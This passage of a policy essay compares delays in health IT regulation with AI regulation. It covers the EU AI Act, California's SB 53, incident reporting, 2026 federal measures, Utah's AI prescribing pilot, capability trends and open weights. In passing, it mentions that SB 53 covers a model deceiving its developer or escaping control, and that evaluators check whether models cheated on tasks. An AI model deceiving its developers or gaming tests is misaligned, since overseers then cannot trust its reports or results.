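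Bonta's most practical objection was that the change would shift work to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use variables such as race, sex or age. Hospitals keep that duty after 28 December, but their vendors no longer have to give them the information. Bonta urged ONC to improve the cards if providers found them hard to use. He also argued that an executive order could not by itself justify the change, because federal law requires an agency to give adequate reasons of its own.

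Most commenters opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the removal. It did respond to objections elsewhere, cutting 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed.

Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital group with its own lawyers and data scientists may well get them. A rural hospital choosing between two EHRs has much less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who can test the tool. ONC could have kept a short card, perhaps listing only the prediction target, the training population and any outside validation. That would have met much of the complaint about burden while keeping the facts that small hospitals can't easily find themselves.

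### How many hospitals use AI, and how many test it?

In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their EHR, up from 66% in 2023, according to ONC's analysis of the American Hospital Association's survey. Most hospitals therefore had such tools before the model card requirement took effect. The requirement was late by the measure of widespread use, though less so than the information-blocking rules.

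About 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their EHR vendor. Around half used tools from other companies, and around half had built some themselves. The card requirement therefore covered the most common source of these tools but left out many tools from other sources.

Hospitals are also adopting generative AI, which writes text such as draft replies to patients. An analysis of the same 2024 survey found that just under a third of hospitals used it within their EHRs and another quarter expected to start within a year. These figures are two years old, so current use is probably higher.

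In ONC's 2024 figures, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI reported evaluating it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% after installation. Nong and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard to the 2023 survey. They found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to run these local tests.

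The stricter measure matters more, since the Michigan results show how much worse a tool can perform than its vendor reports. Both surveys may also overstate the amount of testing, because nobody audits the answers and a hospital can truthfully answer yes after checking one of its ten tools.

### From proposal to binding law

General AI rules apply to developers whatever their industry. The table sets them beside the model cards.

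| Measure | Proposed | Final | Binding from | Months from proposal to binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model cards | April 2023 | December 2023 | 31 December 2024 | 20 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 |
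| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those duties during the negotiations. The EU had started early and still had to catch up with the new technology, but it already had a bill to amend.

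The finished act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans, for example on AI that scores people's social behaviour to their detriment, began in February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2026, an enforcement lag of one year. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

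High-risk systems have the heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in the act, and in August 2027 for AI built into products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

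The Commission's reason is fair. The duties are broad, and a company that builds a compliance system before it can see the standard may have to build it twice. HHS had a similar difficulty with the Security Rule. But a postponement announced less than nine months before the deadline rewards the companies that had not prepared, and may lead them to wait again. Patients and job applicants go without the protection for another 16 months.

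California moved much faster, partly because its law requires less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

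New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and also requires safety plans. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Reporting AI incidents

All three laws require companies to report certain incidents much sooner than the 60 days that HIPAA allows for a large breach.

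| Law | Deadline for the report | Shorter deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office |
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services |
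| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident happened | | A new state office |

A short reporting deadline helps only if the law covers the incident. SB 53 covers events such as a catastrophe, a loss of control over a model that results in injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis patients at one hospital would not qualify, and its developer would probably be too small for the law to apply.

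The EU's definition is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health. But in practice, the reporting duty for high-risk systems has to wait for the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until then, a patient hurt by an AI tool depends mostly on existing laws, such as those on medical devices.

The state laws also differ from breach notification in what they make public. California has no counterpart to HHS's public list of large breaches, and it exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that combines the reports and removes the names. If only three companies report in a year, researchers will learn very little from an anonymous summary about which precautions failed. Secrecy may encourage companies to report candidly, and some details could help attackers, but the state could publish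 more once a company has fixed the problem.

### Federal action in 2026

The US federal government acted quickly on AI in 2026, mostly through executive orders, agreements and existing powers. Congress passed no general AI safety law to authorise these steps, and only one of the three main measures forced a company to do anything.

President Trump signed an executive order in June that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order included a statement that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. It restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

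The Commerce order was binding and had no comment period or compliance date. It shows how short lag can be when an agency already has the power it needs, but other companies cannot easily tell what would lead to the same treatment. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the combination of order and request as licensing in practice. That seems reasonable, since a developer that has watched a rival lose two products will hardly see early access as optional. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the tests are any good.

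The third measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

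These dates are promises, so a company that misses one breaks no law. The order is also awkward, because the companies are supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Auditors could first check whether a company follows its own policies and apply the common standards later. But if the companies publish nothing, outsiders will not know which of these checks the auditors did.

Voluntary commitments are faster than regulation. The accord's first deadline came 93 days after the signing, and no agency could have finished a normal federal rule in that time. A statute can later make voluntary commitments binding, as SB 53 did when it required large developers to publish the kind of safety plan that several already had. Until then, a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes expensive.

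### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried writing the rule and starting the technology at the same time. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens as it treats more people.

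| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it is issued |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah could do this because a 2024 law created an office that can temporarily relax particular rules for a company that accepts conditions. Under this arrangement, recognition, rulemaking, compliance and the first checks happen at about the same time, whereas they took HHS 12 years for the Security Rule. Utah was also building on a narrower use, since it had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

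The numbers in the table are good for catching common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. If the AI makes a dangerous error once in every 100 prescriptions, the chance that at least one appears among the first 500 is over 99%. If it makes one in every 1,000, the chance is only about 39% (1 − 0.999^500). After the first 500 prescriptions, the weekly sample would have to catch the error, and a small sample could easily miss it for months.

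This is probably acceptable for acne creams, because most errors would cause irritation that stops when the patient stops the treatment. The same thresholds would be much too low for blood thinners, because one wrong dose can kill. A state extending the pilot to riskier drugs should base the number of supervised patients on the worst plausible error, and move to sampling only after supervising enough cases to detect that error.

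Staged supervision also depends on what the supervisors do with their findings. Medicare is running an AI pilot called WISeR, in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved about 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. This was far quicker than its first security reviews of hospitals. But CMS did not announce the demands, and the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. Utah could avoid such secrecy by publishing how often its physicians overrule Nolla's AI, starting with the first 100 patients.

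## What differs about AI, and which lessons carry over?

Most lessons from health records carry over to AI, but the same delay tends to do more harm. The leading models improve so quickly that a rule can be out of date before it binds anyone. Errors in an AI tool are also harder to notice than a stolen laptop, and several agencies share responsibility for oversight. But regulators have some advantages. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within days.

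### How much AI progress fits into a delay?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Other models gained 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the top score would rise about 61 points in 52 months, the time between the Cures Act and the compliance date for information blocking.

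Another common measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's original study, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a delay of 52 months would multiply it by 2^(52/7), or about 172.

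| Interval | Months | Rise in Epoch's index (points) | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification, statute to compliance | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| California's SB 53, bill to binding law | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| EU's postponement of high-risk duties | 16 | 19 | 5 |
| AI model cards, proposal to compliance | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Security Rule, compliance to first payment | 39 | 46 | 48 |
| Information blocking, statute to compliance | 52 | 61 | 172 |
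| Security Rule, statute to compliance | 104 | 121 | about 30,000 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, 40 points above the March 2023 version of GPT-4. At that pace, an AI rule that took as long as the information-blocking rules would take effect after one and a half times as much progress, and one that took as long as the Security Rule would take effect after three times as much.

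The bottom rows are arithmetic, not forecasts. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours and that its estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. That analysis gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. Multiplying 12 hours by 172 gives about a year of full-time work, far longer than any METR task.

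Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests several ways of handling uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans, and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10%. But over 52 months, even a 10% error could put the factor of 172 anywhere from 108 to 305.

The rows for a year or two are safer, and if anything too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including the time horizon, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual coding problems and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A rule about hacking may therefore become outdated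 much faster than one about medical advice.

Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

AI progress may be speeding up as AI does more AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If other companies sped up as much, AI would advance nearly as far during a 12-month rulemaking as it would have in two years at the old pace.

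The figures on hospitals and EHRs measure adoption, which is different from capability. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the top score on Epoch's capability index rose from 126 to 143, but the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose only from 66% to 71%. Capability and adoption aren't closely connected, since a new chatbot from OpenAI doesn't improve a hospital's sepsis alert.

Even inside AI companies, the use of AI lags behind what benchmark results suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a projection from benchmark scores with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. The projection put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours as of 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

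Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, and METR gives the same warning about its own tasks. The estimated size of the gap is less convincing, because 26.7 hours is well beyond the range that METR can measure.

As with health records, the right starting point for measuring regulatory lag depends on the rule. For rules about what a model could help an attacker do, officials should track capability. For rules on AI that prescribes drugs or selects patients, adoption matters more, and the lags seen in health IT are a better guide.

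Because AI changes quickly, delay in revising rules does more harm than any other part of regulatory lag. HHS refused in 2003 to set a minimum encryption strength because it expected any figure to go out of date. California's SB 53 contains a threshold that could go out of date in the same way, 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law will miss some of the models legislators meant it to cover.

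### Few developers, many users

Enforcement should be much easier for rules on AI developers than it was for HIPAA, which covers thousands of hospitals along with medical practices, insurers and contractors. OCR's second round of audits reached 207 organisations. Six AI companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, and 207 audits would cover each of them more than 30 times. All 13 models that set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

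The advantage shrinks quickly below the top. At least 13 organisations, several of them in China, released models in 2026 that Epoch scored. Any hospital, school or employer can use one of their models, so rules on using AI will face the same enforcement problem as HIPAA.

Having few developers doesn't guarantee good access to information. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined a large amount of unpublished data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

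METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and praises OpenAI for publishing more. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep the redacted evidence from competitors, since publishing research methods could speed up the whole field. But while METR had to rely on the company's consent, a regulator with the legal power to demand documents could read them all and still keep them confidential.

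Having few firms also makes it easier for the industry to shape its own rules. In Medical Xpress' *AI regulation will have a significant effect on health sciences, expert says* (2023), Laura Stark, a historian of medicine at Vanderbilt University, argues that some AI leaders asked for regulation on condition that companies set its terms. She compares them with Henry Beecher, a founder of American bioethics who wanted scientists to judge the ethics of their own experiments. Beecher lost, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974.

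More recently, ONC cited EHR vendors' complaints when it proposed to repeal the AI model card requirement. Three or four AI companies can agree on a position more easily than dozens of vendors can. The AI companies also know more than any agency about how their models work, so officials will need their help to write the rules. Government testers with their own access to the models would reduce that dependence.

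### Which AI harms can anyone undo?

Health records led to both recoverable and permanent losses, and so does AI. The table applies the same tests to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Can money make it good? | Can a later rule reverse it? | Has anyone made it good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice from a hosted model | Usually, if the loss is financial | No, but it can protect later users | Partly, because the company can fix the model, though earlier users may never hear of it |
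| Attacks using a model with released weights | Only the financial damage | No | No, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Health data that an AI service leaks | Only the fraud that follows | No | Barely, if breach settlements are a guide |
| Injury from a missed diagnosis or a wrong drug | Only the cost of care and lost income | No | Only for patients who can prove the cause |

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. That is why the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic worked quickly. No health regulator's order could have taken effect that quickly for an EHR, because each hospital had its own installation with years of records in it.

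A model becomes harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. If a hospital uses one to draft notes and sort urgent messages, a sudden withdrawal would cause some of the same disruption as the Change Healthcare outage. A rule that allows emergency withdrawal should also require hospitals to keep a way of working without the model, while that is still easy to arrange.

The case for acting before harm appears is clearest when a model's weights are released. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest among models with public weights on Epoch's index of hacking skills. Its score was about the same as those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

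Officials therefore have about half a year between the first closed model with a dangerous hacking skill and a downloadable model with the same skill. Of the health rules, only breach notification took effect nearly that quickly, seven months after its statute. If a rule on releasing weights took 20 months from the closed model's appearance, as long as the model cards took, it would take effect more than a year after the downloadable model appeared.

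Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so waiting has option value, as it did for the wild land in Arrow and Fisher's analysis. But publishing also has benefits. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone. An American rule restricting publication also wouldn't bind Z.ai, a Chinese company, and might only ensure that the strongest open models come from China.

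A short delay seems the best compromise. If a model scores above a set level on a test of hacking or biological weapons skills, its developer could hold back the weights and publish them after defenders have had some months to prepare. This would lose little of the benefit of publishing, and a mistaken delay would be much easier to correct than a mistaken release.

### Errors that nobody reports

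When thieves take a laptop, somebody misses it. A model's mistakes can go unnoticed for years because each one looks like ordinary bad luck.

Suppose a hospital has 500 sepsis patients a year and uses a tool that supposedly catches 80% of cases, so it expects about 100 misses. If the tool performs as badly as Epic's did in Michigan, where it missed 67%, it will miss 335. None of the 235 extra misses will look like an incident, because doctors will spot many of the patients anyway and some patients with sepsis die even with prompt treatment. The hospital will discover the problem only if it lists all its sepsis patients and checks how many triggered an alert.

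An equivalent of breach notification would therefore have to count rates as well as events. A useful report would give:

- the tool and its version;
- how many patients it assessed;
- how many cases it missed, and how many of its alerts were false;
- how those rates compare with the vendor's published figures;
- how many patients the errors are known to have hurt, and how anyone found out.

Hospitals have the outcome data, while vendors know which version of the software is in use and can compare results across customers, so both would need to be required to report. Breach notification rules already divide reporting between hospitals and their contractors in a similar way.

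The trigger for reporting AI errors should be a number. HHS dropped its harm test for data breaches because the test left too much to judgement. For AI, the trigger could be a miss rate that exceeds the vendor's figure by a set margin over a minimum number of cases. HHS could also offer an exemption like the one for encrypted data, which probably improved security more than the letters to patients did. For instance, it could promise not to fine a hospital for errors that the hospital found through its own testing and reported promptly. In 2023, fewer than half of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for bias on their own patients, so this incentive could lead many more to test.

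The federal government came close to starting such a record. *Regu(AI)ting Health*, by Wong, Ezzell and Slater, reports that President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump later revoked, directed HHS to set up a programme to track clinical errors caused by AI.

With general-purpose models, even the developer may not know what a model can do. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR, a small nonprofit, needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated on the tasks. METR doesn't promise to test every release, and its time-horizon page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a published result. In a settled regulatory system, the law would probably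 require somebody to do this testing.

### Where HIPAA stops

No single agency has jurisdiction over every use of a general-purpose model. If a woman describes her symptoms to a chatbot in her clinic's patient portal, HIPAA protects what she types, and the company running the chatbot is the clinic's business associate. If she types the same words into the same model through a consumer app, HIPAA doesn't apply, because the app's owner is neither a provider nor working for one.

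The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, may step in. It enforces a separate breach rule, authorised by the HITECH Act, for health records that people keep for themselves. Wong, Ezzell and Slater report that the FTC first applied that rule in 2023, about 14 years after the act. That is a longer wait than for any of the three HHS rules. They also note that FTC settlements with health companies including GoodRx and BetterHelp came to nearly $10 million. If the app diagnoses disease, it may also count as a medical device, regulated by the FDA. The FDA has acknowledged that it didn't design its device approval routes with AI in mind.

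Dividing responsibility among agencies delays the start of regulation, because each agency can wait for another to act. For example, ONC left algorithm safety to others when it removed the model cards.

In The Regulatory Review, Nicolas Terry traces the gap in HIPAA to its origins in medical confidentiality, which assumes that patients knowingly tell things to their doctors. Data brokers exploit the gap by combining data that HIPAA doesn't cover into something close to a medical record. Terry thinks HIPAA is too closely tied to the structure of American healthcare to be a model for other fields, though he credits it with protecting patients better than the law protects most consumer data.

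His criticism applies directly to AI. A law that attaches duties to the data or to the decision would cover the woman's symptoms in both places. Congress would have to write it, because no agency can extend its own jurisdiction that far. But Congress has not agreed even on a general consumer data law, so scope is probably the hardest of these differences to fix.

### Should the rules come before the harm?

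In the 2011 book on the pacing problem, Andrew Askland advised following a technology from the start, before its design becomes hard to change. Experience with health records supports much of this advice, since hospitals became dependent on their vendors and the early record of breaches is missing.

But compliance with an early rule can go unchecked, as it did with the Security Rule, or the rule can miss what turns out to matter, as the EU's first draft of the AI Act did. Acting early works best for duties that regulators can set without predicting how the technology will develop, such as reporting incidents, keeping records and letting inspectors in.

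Others worry that early rules will lock in the wrong things and slow useful technology. This worry draws on the Collingridge dilemma, and the best-known evidence for it is Miller and Tucker's study of state privacy laws and EHR adoption.

The history of health IT regulation supports this objection less than it first seems to. Miller and Tucker studied limits on sharing data rather than safety duties, and their estimate is shaky. The Security Rule's main fault was being too general, not too rigid. For AI, the objection is strongest against rules that specify a technique or a number, and weak against a duty to test and report.

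Stark's answer is to keep AI rules "as nimble as the science they regulate" and to treat regulation as a project that never ends. Marchant and colleagues proposed expiry dates with the same aim. Staged duties and technical standards written by outside bodies are other ways to do it. Together these methods look like an escape from the choice between early and late, but each of them has failed somewhere in the cases above:

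- **Expiry dates.** An agency that misses its deadlines by years will let good rules lapse. If the Security Rule had expired after ten years, hospitals might have had no federal security rule from 2013.
- **Staged duties.** Utah's prescribing pilot shows how well these can work on a small scale. The EU staged its duties too, and then postponed the most important stage.
- **Delegated standards.** HHS found no suitable industry standards for the Security Rule, and the EU's standards bodies were late with those for high-risk AI.

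The flexible approach is still the best of the three, provided that somebody faces a consequence when the work is late. Congress did this with the fallback standard in the breach notification law, and HHS met that deadline. An AI law could do the same by giving a standards body 12 months and setting a plain default duty, such as independent testing before release, that applies if the body is late. At a review date, the existing rule should stay in force until the agency replaces it. Legislators would still have to choose between acting early and acting late, since they must pick the default before they know much about the harm, but a poor choice would be easier to correct.

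### Five predictions

If the history of health IT regulation is a good guide, governments will pass AI rules much faster than they enforce them. These predictions test that claim and the claims about reporting and released weights.

| Prediction | Basis | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California will not announce a penalty or paid settlement under SB 53 before 2028 | The shortest wait for enforcement of a health rule was 39 months, and this allows 24 | 85% | A court order or settlement with a payment by 31 December 2027 |
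| No EU country will fine anyone for breaking the AI Act's high-risk duties before 2029 | The duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the EU has already postponed them once | 90% | A published fine by 31 December 2028 |
| California's first yearly summary will cover fewer than ten serious AI incidents | SB 53 sets a very high bar, and fewer than half of large health breaches were public before reporting was compulsory | 70% | A summary covering ten or more |
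| HHS will not finish a replacement for the model cards before 20 January 2029 | The same administration repealed them, and changes of president explain long delays better than procedure does | 85% | A final rule that requires vendors to disclose such facts |
| A model with public weights will match GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index before any binding federal limit on releasing weights takes effect | Public weights trail by six to seven months in hacking skills, and only one health rule took effect within seven months | 80% | A binding limit that takes effect first |

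Of the predictions drawn from health IT, the one about SB 53 penalties could most easily prove wrong because AI is different. California has only a handful of companies to watch, and each must publish its safety plan, so a journalist or a former employee could show that a company had broken its promises. If the attorney general does win a payment by the end of 2027, the small number of companies will probably be the reason.

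The prediction about weights could be wrong because the government can already act without a new law. The Commerce Department might apply export controls to weights, as it did to Anthropic's hosted models. It would have to act before publication, because the weights could not be withdrawn even a day later.
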